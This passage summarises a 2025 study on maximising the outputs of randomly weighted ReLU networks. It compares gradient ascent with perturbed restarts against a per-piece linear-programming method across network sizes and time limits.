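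For larger networks, researchers use gradient methods instead. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, maximised the outputs of networks with 10 to 1,000 inputs, 2 to 8 hidden layers and 100 to 10,000 neurons per layer. Despite the title, the weights were random, as in earlier benchmarks. The method takes gradient steps and, when progress stalls, restarts from a slightly perturbed copy of the best input so far. It cannot detect a stall from a small gradient, because the gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear piece.

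They compared it with a method that solves a linear program in each piece it visits. That method had scaled better in earlier tests than running Gurobi on the whole network.

| Networks | Better method in two-hour runs |
|---|---|
| Fewest layers and neurons | Linear programs |
| Larger networks | Gradient steps with perturbed restarts |

Each linear program makes more progress than a gradient step but takes much longer, so the linear-program method also did relatively better as the time limit grew. Perturbed restarts also beat plain gradient ascent, probably because plain ascent gets stuck at local optima. All of these methods are local searches. When a gradient method wins, it has found a better input within two hours, but it gives no bound on how much better the best input might be.
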